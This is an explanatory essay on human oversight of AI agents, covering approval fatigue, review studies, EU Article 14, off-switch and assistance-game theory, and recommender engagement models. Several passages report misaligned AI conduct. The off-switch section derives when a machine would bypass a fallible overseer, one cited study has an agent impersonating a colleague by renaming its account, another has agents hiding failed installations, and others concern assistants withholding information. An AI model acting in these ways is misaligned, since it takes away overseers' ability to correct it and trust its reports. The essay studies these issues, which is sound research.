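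Many users turn approval prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching for problems. The extra interruptions suggest that they are still paying some attention, but don't show how many faults they miss.

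*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

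Approvals can also mislead a system that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that inferred preferences from approvals would treat actions its user was too tired to reject as actions the user wanted.

### Plans, tests and a quick look

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the authors do. The developers put much of their effort into the time before the agent started, when they set limits, drafted plans with it and split up tasks. They rarely watched the agent work. Afterwards, they relied on shortcuts:

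- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Some of this is sensible, because nobody can read everything. One developer argued that with good enough tests, people wouldn't need to read the code at all. But that depends on the quality of the tests, and Wen and colleagues found that models trained to pass simple tests learned to write programs that failed harder ones. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and longer tasks leave more to skim.

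Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make oversight harder than earlier AI systems did. Users have to pursue their own goal and check the agent at the same time, while it produces plans, reasoning and results faster than they can read them. Over time, users also lose practice at the work they are judging. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator has the least practice when the machine most needs help. The paper also predicts that if developers train agents on tired users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to skim and approve, but it has no experiment that tests this.

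In a laboratory study, people accepted an AI agent's faulty code more often than they fixed it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still left 43 of the 71 defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it.

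Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Two thirds of the tasks contained some kind of fault, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than most people at work.

### Twice as many pull requests and no more reversals

Evidence from one mid-sized software company gives no sign that developers had to undo more code, as they should if people checked less carefully and let more bad code through. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with enough data for the main analysis, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests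 that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, so it may have caught faults that people no longer looked for.

A reversion rate counts only the faults that someone finds:

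share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone finds the fault and reverts the change

If 2% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of those, they revert 1% of all changes. If 4% are faulty and they find and revert a quarter, they also revert 1%. A drop in attention could cause this shift, with developers letting in more faults and later finding a smaller share of them.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues looked for this and found that within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same body of code. They acknowledge that these measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out a slow decline.

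Reviewers elsewhere have also been writing less about code, whether or not AI helped produce it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed pull requests from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% of that level for other changes. The study could not yet detect any use of AI in early 2024.

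### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Ordinary coding agents are generally not on the high-risk list, so the duties would not cover most of the people in the studies above.

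Being aware of a bias may not help people much in resisting it. In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges who were familiar with a bias resisted it no better than those who weren't. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch, so a system could provide every control the article requires while its overseers still miss most harmful actions.

### Fewer and better prompts

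The simplest remedy is to ask people less often. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can edit files in the user's project without asking, because users can undo those edits. A classifier checks riskier actions. In Anthropic's published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

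At these rates, the classifier would flag about 12 of the 1,000 actions in the example, and eight of the 12 would be harmful. A person who received only those 12 would have good reason to read each one carefully. But nobody would look at the two harmful actions the classifier missed. Claude Code often doesn't involve the user even when it blocks an action, because the agent first looks for a safer way to proceed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

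A prompt can also give people better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. It asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent earlier copied raw invoice data into it. The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, with one of four kinds of prompt. Three of them are shown here:

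| | Short description | Full log of events | Summary of the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

The log and the summary contained the same facts, and the difference in harmful approvals between them could be due to chance. Both did much better than the short description. But half the requests were harmful and the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the study didn't test rare faults or long sessions.

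Even if these rates held at work, the better prompt would take reviewers about twice as long. For 1,000 actions with ten harmful ones, reviewers who saw the short description would approve five or six harmful actions, block about 80 harmless ones and take around four and a half hours. With the summary, they would approve two or three harmful actions, block about 140 harmless ones and take around nine hours. Few people would spend that long on approvals, so a detailed prompt makes sense mainly when something else has already narrowed down the actions to review.

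### Planted faults and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Adding 40 planted faults to the 1,000 actions would make faults less rare, raising their share from 1% to almost 5%. It would also provide an estimate of c, the share of faults the reviewer catches, which can't be measured in ordinary work because nobody knows how many faults slipped through. If the reviewer caught 24 of the 40, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% of faults from one who catches 90%, provided the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones.

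The boost to attention may not last. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that planted faults would have to appear often. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge the overseers' performance.

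Rotation means moving people to other work before their attention fades. The results from Mackworth and Anthropic support it for long stretches of watching or approving. It may help less with work that keeps people engaged, since the Swedish nurses' ratings showed no sign of fatigue before breaks. Rotation also has a drawback with agents, because a replacement has to learn what the agent has already done, and the request to send report.csv looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that history.

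### Actions that people can undo

If people will miss some faults, designers can try to make those faults reversible. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is easy, but other actions have effects outside the agent's workspace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back or recalled the message.

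The researchers used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after the restore.

Someone also has to notice the fault before undoing it becomes impractical. In half of the runs, the error entered within the first 18% of the steps, and the failure typically took most of the run to show. By then, undoing the error would mean discarding most of the work that came after it.

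## Assistance games: learning a person's goals from how the person acts

An agent that might have misunderstood its user should check with them before it does something hard to undo. Approval prompts force it to check. In an assistance game, the agent's objective is to give the user what they want, but it has incomplete information about what that is, so the objective itself can lead it to check.

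### One goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formal definition. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for the person's goal and which only the person observes. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Together they try to maximize

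J = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, hₜ and mₜ are the person's and the machine's actions, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest possible J. Since J is an average over the goals a person might have, someone whose goal the designers thought unlikely may still get poor help.

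The full solution assumes that:

- θ covers everything the person cares about and stays fixed during the game
- both players know the machine's starting probabilities
- the machine knows how the person's actions depend on θ
- the person also plays optimally, which can include acting in ways that teach the machine

Designers can drop the last assumption by choosing a different model of the person and computing the machine's best response to it, but the machine is then optimal only for people who act as that model predicts. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games much faster to solve and relaxed the assumption of rationality, but their method still assumes that the person fully knows their own goal.

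The main attraction of assistance games is that the reward depends on the person's real goal instead of their ratings, so a machine gains nothing by just looking successful. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the opposite outcome to the one from Lang and colleagues, in which training on ratings taught an agent to hide failed installations. Suppose an installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, and skipping the experiment is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person skips it. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best machine turns logging on.

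### Why a machine would leave its off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U while the machine does not. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

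Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows every action worth more than 0 and blocks every action worth less. Deferring to such a person keeps all the good outcomes and replaces each bad one with 0, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

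- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

### An overseer who errs, and one who approves everything

If the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This equals 2 when e is 0.4. Above that rate, a machine that maximizes expected value will bypass the overseer even if its programming has no faults.

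The limit on e also depends on how confident the machine is. If it assigns probability p to the action being good, where p is at least one half, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the overseer has to be wrong less often than the machine expects to be. At 60% confidence, the overseer's error rate must be below 40%, but at 99% it must be below 1%. A machine that keeps learning about a person will therefore defer less over time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the machine is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational.

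That can be the right behavior. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the machine can also be confident because its model of the person is wrong, and then it bypasses the correction it needs.

If the overseer approves everything, as many people nearly do with permission prompts, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. The machine has no incentive to disable the off switch, but every bad action still goes ahead. If asking took even a little time, the machine would do better not to ask.

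A machine that mistook this overseer for a rational one would also raise its confidence from 60% to 100% after an approval and could then stop asking about similar actions.

For overseers between these extremes, let c be the share of bad actions they block and f the share of good actions they block. In the example, Δ = 4c − 6f. In Anthropic's figures for coding agents, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and about 3% of all prompts, which would make Δ roughly 0.36 out of a possible 4. If only 1% of actions were bad, with the same stakes, Δ would be 0.1c − 9.9f, or about −0.28 for these people. The machine would then bypass them unless a bad action did at least 22 times as much harm as a good one did good.

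Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person with the Boltzmann formula. If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction is any decision that overrules the machine's best guess. Someone who presses the switch at random has a slope of zero, so only the cost remains. A Boltzmann-rational person has a positive slope and rarely errs when much is at stake. At β = 1, they would allow an action worth −10 about once in 22,000 times, and one worth −0.1 nearly half the time. Someone who approves by habit can be just as careless with a dangerous action as with a trivial one, so this model is too optimistic about them.

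*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula as typically unrealistic assumptions. It derives the machine's choice for any beliefs and any distribution of irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the machine less certain would give it more incentive to defer, but would also make it less useful, because it has to choose which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options. They also assume that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. A machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

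### Opposite goals that fit the same behavior

To decide when to defer, the machine needs a good estimate of how often the person errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone is not enough to learn a person's biases along with their goals. In their model, the machine sees only the person's actions, which come from a reward function that holds the goals and a planner that turns those goals into actions and contains all the person's biases.

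Someone who always chooses cake over fruit might prefer cake and choose well, might prefer fruit and always choose what they like less, or might have no preference and take cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices. Watching the person in more situations won't show which one is right, because an observer can extend each explanation to fit whatever the person does next.

The Boltzmann formula has the same problem. Reversing the signs of β and both options' values leaves every probability unchanged. Designers rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive, but they can't confirm this from any record of choices.

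When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails for inferring a person's goals from behavior when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that produces the right goals and planner (the process that turns goals into actions) needs only a small addition to produce the opposite goals and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goals it is given. Some bad explanations, such as the theory that people want exactly what they do, are even close to the simplest possible.

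A realistic explanation needs much more detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of their preferences would have to include the size of this effect, why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varied from person to person. A preference for simplicity would favor theories that leave out all of these details.

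The result about opposite goals is proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that the true explanation is much more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The proven result alone is troubling, because a machine that can't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite has no way to determine whether it is helping or harming that person.

People nevertheless work out one another's goals every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building a minimal set of these assumptions into machines. But people don't fully agree on them. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed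 their minds after hearing an argument.

### Learning a bias and knowing one

Another reply is to start from some assumption and learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this with a planner that a learning algorithm could adjust to fit the person. This approach sometimes recovered goals better than a method with the wrong assumption about the person's bias. But the adjustable planner was less accurate than an exact one, and this loss was much larger than the gain. The paper recommends combining learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

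A person's bias can help a machine learn their goals if the machine knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their path reveals nothing about their preference. An overoptimistic person risks the hole and heads for the reward they value more. A machine that knows the person is overoptimistic can therefore learn more from them than from a rational person. This works only if the machine assumes the right bias. The paper also found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can do more harm than the bias itself.

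### How much a small modeling error costs

No model of a person will be perfect, and even a nearly correct one can lead to badly wrong conclusions about the person's goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with continuous actions. For any set of observations, it is possible to construct a person whose behavior is as close as desired to the assumed model in every situation, but whose goals are very far from the inferred ones. The construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data.

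They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the goals ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the model and the person

The difference is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on goals. A better model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error. The result requires, roughly, that as a goal becomes more important, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. This is true of many natural biases, but it fails in a simple navigation task. In the paper's experiments, including one with data from people landing a simulated spacecraft, small modeling errors did not lead to large errors in the inferred goals.

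Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild modeling errors can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of goals fits the data best, which is usually false, and that nobody knows how often Hong and colleagues' condition on behavior holds. They also reject the measure Hong and colleagues use for errors in goals.

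The size of an error in inferred goals depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a person at β = 1 values B more than A by 0.01, so they would choose A 49.75% of the time. A slight habit of taking the first option, A, has the same effect as adding 0.02 to A's value, so they choose it 50.25% of the time. A machine unaware of this habit will infer that A is better by 0.01. By the measure of Hong and colleagues, the error is just 0.02², or 0.0004. Skalse and Abate ignore the size of the numbers and compare how the person's actual goals and the inferred goals rank possible behavior. By their measure, the error is the largest possible, because the ranking is reversed.

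A machine that makes this choice once loses only 0.01, so the first measure describes the loss better. The second is a better guide to the risk when the machine can pursue whatever distinguishes A from B much further than the person ever did, as chatbots can with the length of their answers.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested different models of the person in an assistance game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person and the assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each one wrongly placed or removed. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, one for each possible house, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20.

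The researchers built eight models of the person. Two learned to build efficiently for reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people, who played 18 sessions in total. The other three combined imitation with planning. The table shows four of the eight models, and a lower prediction error is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished in 3 minutes | House finished in 10 minutes |
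|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with planning | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | none | 25% | 80% |

If the errors are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the last model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 14%, while the Boltzmann-like model gave it about 1 in 200,000. The Boltzmann-like model also built as much in three minutes as people did in ten.

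Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning generally did best. This may be because an assistant that expects a fast, nearly perfect builder reads too much into a real person's pauses and mistakes.

They then had 16 people test the assistant trained with the last model in the table. Each person practiced building a house and then, in varying order, built it again alone, with this assistant, with one trained only to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. When someone removed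 a block because a wall was too tall, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with real people when the model of the person comes from human data. But the blueprint gave everyone an exact, unchanging goal, which people rarely have when they ask for advice or write software. The comparison also left out a fully RLHF-trained assistant because the researchers found RLHF hard to apply to single moves in the game.

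For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play the user and another judge whether the task was done. The judge would see the full task description, so the chatbot would earn no reward for fooling the simulated user. The guarantee would depend on the judge and on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

### When hiding information helps the person

An assistant that fully shares a person's goals can still have reason to withhold information from them. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations when it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. For instance, an assistant that can't send messages might remove incompatible software versions from a list so that the person picks one that works. The assistant no longer has this reason if it can explain the problem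 freely and the person understands.

Boltzmann-rational behavior creates another reason. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the person values that setting at the average, 4. At β = 1:

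- With the summary, the person picks the better setting 98.2% of the time, for an average value of 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93.
- With the manual, they pick it 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% when it is worth 7, for an average of about 3.86.

The assistant does slightly better by showing only the summary. Emmons and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't take length into account. The advantage exists because a Boltzmann-rational person becomes careless on learning that little is at stake. The paper did not test whether real people do this to the same degree.

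The advantage also depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual is better, averaging 3.71 against the summary's 3.52. The two are about equal when β is just under 0.8. An assistant that overestimated this person's consistency would therefore withhold information the person could have used.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the assistant knew something about two of them that the person didn't. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to choosing for the person. As the person became more rational, the assistant lost more by hiding that many, because doing so wasted what the person knew.

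The person can still form accurate beliefs about the world if they know the assistant's strategy, including when the assistant hides things, but few users know the strategy of the software they use.

### Correcting the machine in one round

Even a fully rational person may be unable to correct a machine that misreads them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the robot is considering two possible shapes. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

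The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wanted the second shape would then place the side block first half the time. If the robot initially gives the person's real goal probability b, seeing the side block raises this to

2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong shape. The robot would also complete the wrong shape if the person placed a block on top instead. Whenever b starts below one third, the person cannot prevent the mistake with any move, however rational the robot believes them to be.

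In the proposed solution, the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. A person who wanted the second shape would then start with the block on top, which only that shape needs, so if the person starts with a side block, the robot can infer that the goal is the first shape. One round of this reasoning provably gives an optimal solution if each goal leads to a distinguishable action. The proof assumes that the robot's list of possible goals includes the person's real one, that both players know the robot's initial beliefs, and that the person makes no clearly pointless moves.

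Critics worry that this approach depends on whether people really intend to teach. The authors reply that it gives people more control over the outcome even if the model is inaccurate. But someone who wants the second shape and places the side block first without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. The method helps people who know how the robot will interpret their actions, but it may make outcomes worse for those who don't.

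### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who start without a shared way of communicating and develop one over T rounds. Their algorithms guarantee that

total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × reward of the best fixed pair of strategies − shortfall

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, so the first factor is about 63%. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the two players share a random code beforehand. To cut the average shortfall per round to a tenth, they would need about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it. The authors also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63%, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

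The guarantee requires a lot of the person, who must follow a specified learning algorithm that calculates good strategies for both players. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after each round, which in practice would require someone to report it accurately. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant has done. Without this last condition, learning provably runs into fundamental limits.

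### Options that a person cannot rank

All these models assume that a person can rank any two options or consider them equal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that some options are incomparable to the person choosing. One answer might be kinder and another more accurate, with no common scale for the two. Someone who has to pick anyway may choose differently on different days, and the machine will interpret this as irrationality. In the off-switch game, the machine would have less reason to defer to them.

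Incomparable options differ from equal ones. If two answers are equally good and the value of one rises by 1, a person at β = 1 should choose the improved answer 73% of the time. If the answers are incomparable, the person may still choose each about half the time after the same improvement. A reward model fitted to those choices would assign the improvement no value. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want machines to represent incomplete preferences instead of ranking every pair on one scale.

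They also propose a different basis for the off switch, in which an instruction to shut down would take absolute priority over the task, however valuable finishing it might be. The machine would obey without judging whether the person was rational. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, it would stop even for an overseer who was wrong more than 40% of the time, although stopping would lose some value. The rule has no effect with an overseer who approves everything, because that person never gives the instruction.

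## Recommender systems: reading wants from clicks

A recommender system infers what people want from their behavior, as the machine in an assistance game does, but that behavior may be idle scrolling on a bus rather than an attempt to get something done.

### From one click to the next feed

Platforms use the word engagement for clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and anything else they can see users do. An engagement-based feed works as a loop:

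1. The platform logs what each user clicks on, watches and replies to.
2. A model trained on these logs predicts what a user will do with each new post.
3. The ranking puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top.
4. Users react to the posts they see, and their reactions become the next logs.

Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this goal is too general to determine which post a particular user should see next. A prediction of engagement is specific enough to determine that.

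The ranking typically maximizes a weighted sum of predictions:

score = Σ wₖ · P(the user does k)

where k stands for a kind of engagement and wₖ for its weight. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.10, while a post with a 1% chance of each scores 0.28 and goes above it. This happens even if the user would reply only to complain.

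The weights rely on revealed preference, because maximizing the score serves users only if each action shows, in proportion to its weight, that they wanted to see the post. The data from this loop also has a gap, because users can't react to posts that the ranking never showed them.

### A self that starts and a self that keeps going

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people can end up regretting hours spent online even if a platform cares only about their welfare, as long as it measures that welfare by engagement. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

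Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. A deliberate self decides whether to open the app and would like to leave once it has had enough. An impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the deliberate self can leave. The model has four parameters:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- W is what the time spent on an item would be worth elsewhere.
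- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self. The paper calls this moreishness.

On average, the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then adds another p/(1 − p), each of which costs W and gives the user nothing. This leads to two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

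The deliberate self doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. If p is zero, the impulsive self plays no part and revealed preference works, because a longer session caused by a higher q means a happier user.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them better.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
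|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user's benefit shrinks, and they are longest, at 7.5 items, when p is about 0.71 and the benefit reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no benefit. Beyond that setting, the deliberate self expects to lose by opening the app and quits, so the platform's engagement, which had been rising steadily, drops to zero.

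The platform could also have reached six items per session by holding people's interest for longer, with q at about 0.83 and p still at zero. The net benefit would have been 3.0 instead of 1.5. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which change it has made.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping content is often more enjoyable too. If v̄ in the example rose by 0.1 for every 0.1 increase in p, the user's benefit would climb from 2.5 to about 4.0 at p = 0.55, then fall to zero at p = 0.87. Engagement would rise throughout, so it would track the user's benefit only up to p = 0.55. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

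The model relaxes the assumption of rationality only for the decision to keep watching. It still assumes that users correctly estimate how much a whole session will be worth, which keeps the benefit from falling below zero. Someone who opens the app out of habit doesn't make that estimate, so their benefit can be negative. At p = 0.9, that person would watch 14 items and lose 6.5 per session, while the platform would record its best result yet.

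### Steering a feed by skipping

Users who know that a system learns from their behavior can try to teach it, for example by skipping whatever they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead they would have to think. The model splits each user into a deliberate self, which decides whether to engage with each item, and an impulsive self, which decides for how long. The system estimates the user's type from what they accept and skip, then recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

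One of the paper's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to this person and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but the singer holds their attention for twice as long. Most other listeners want the singer, so the system starts there. If the person skips the first song, they get nothing from it, but the system recognizes their type and plays calm music from then on. Over n songs, skipping yields 10(n − 1) and accepting everything yields 8n. Skipping is better only if the person looks more than five songs ahead. In general, with r for the value of a song,

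songs to look ahead > r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. It grows as the tempting option gets closer in value to the better one. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the person would have to look 10 songs ahead, and if they were worth 9.5, the person would have to look 20 ahead. Someone who doesn't look that far ahead accepts every song, so the system never changes. With the original values, that person would get a total value of 800 from 100 songs instead of 990.

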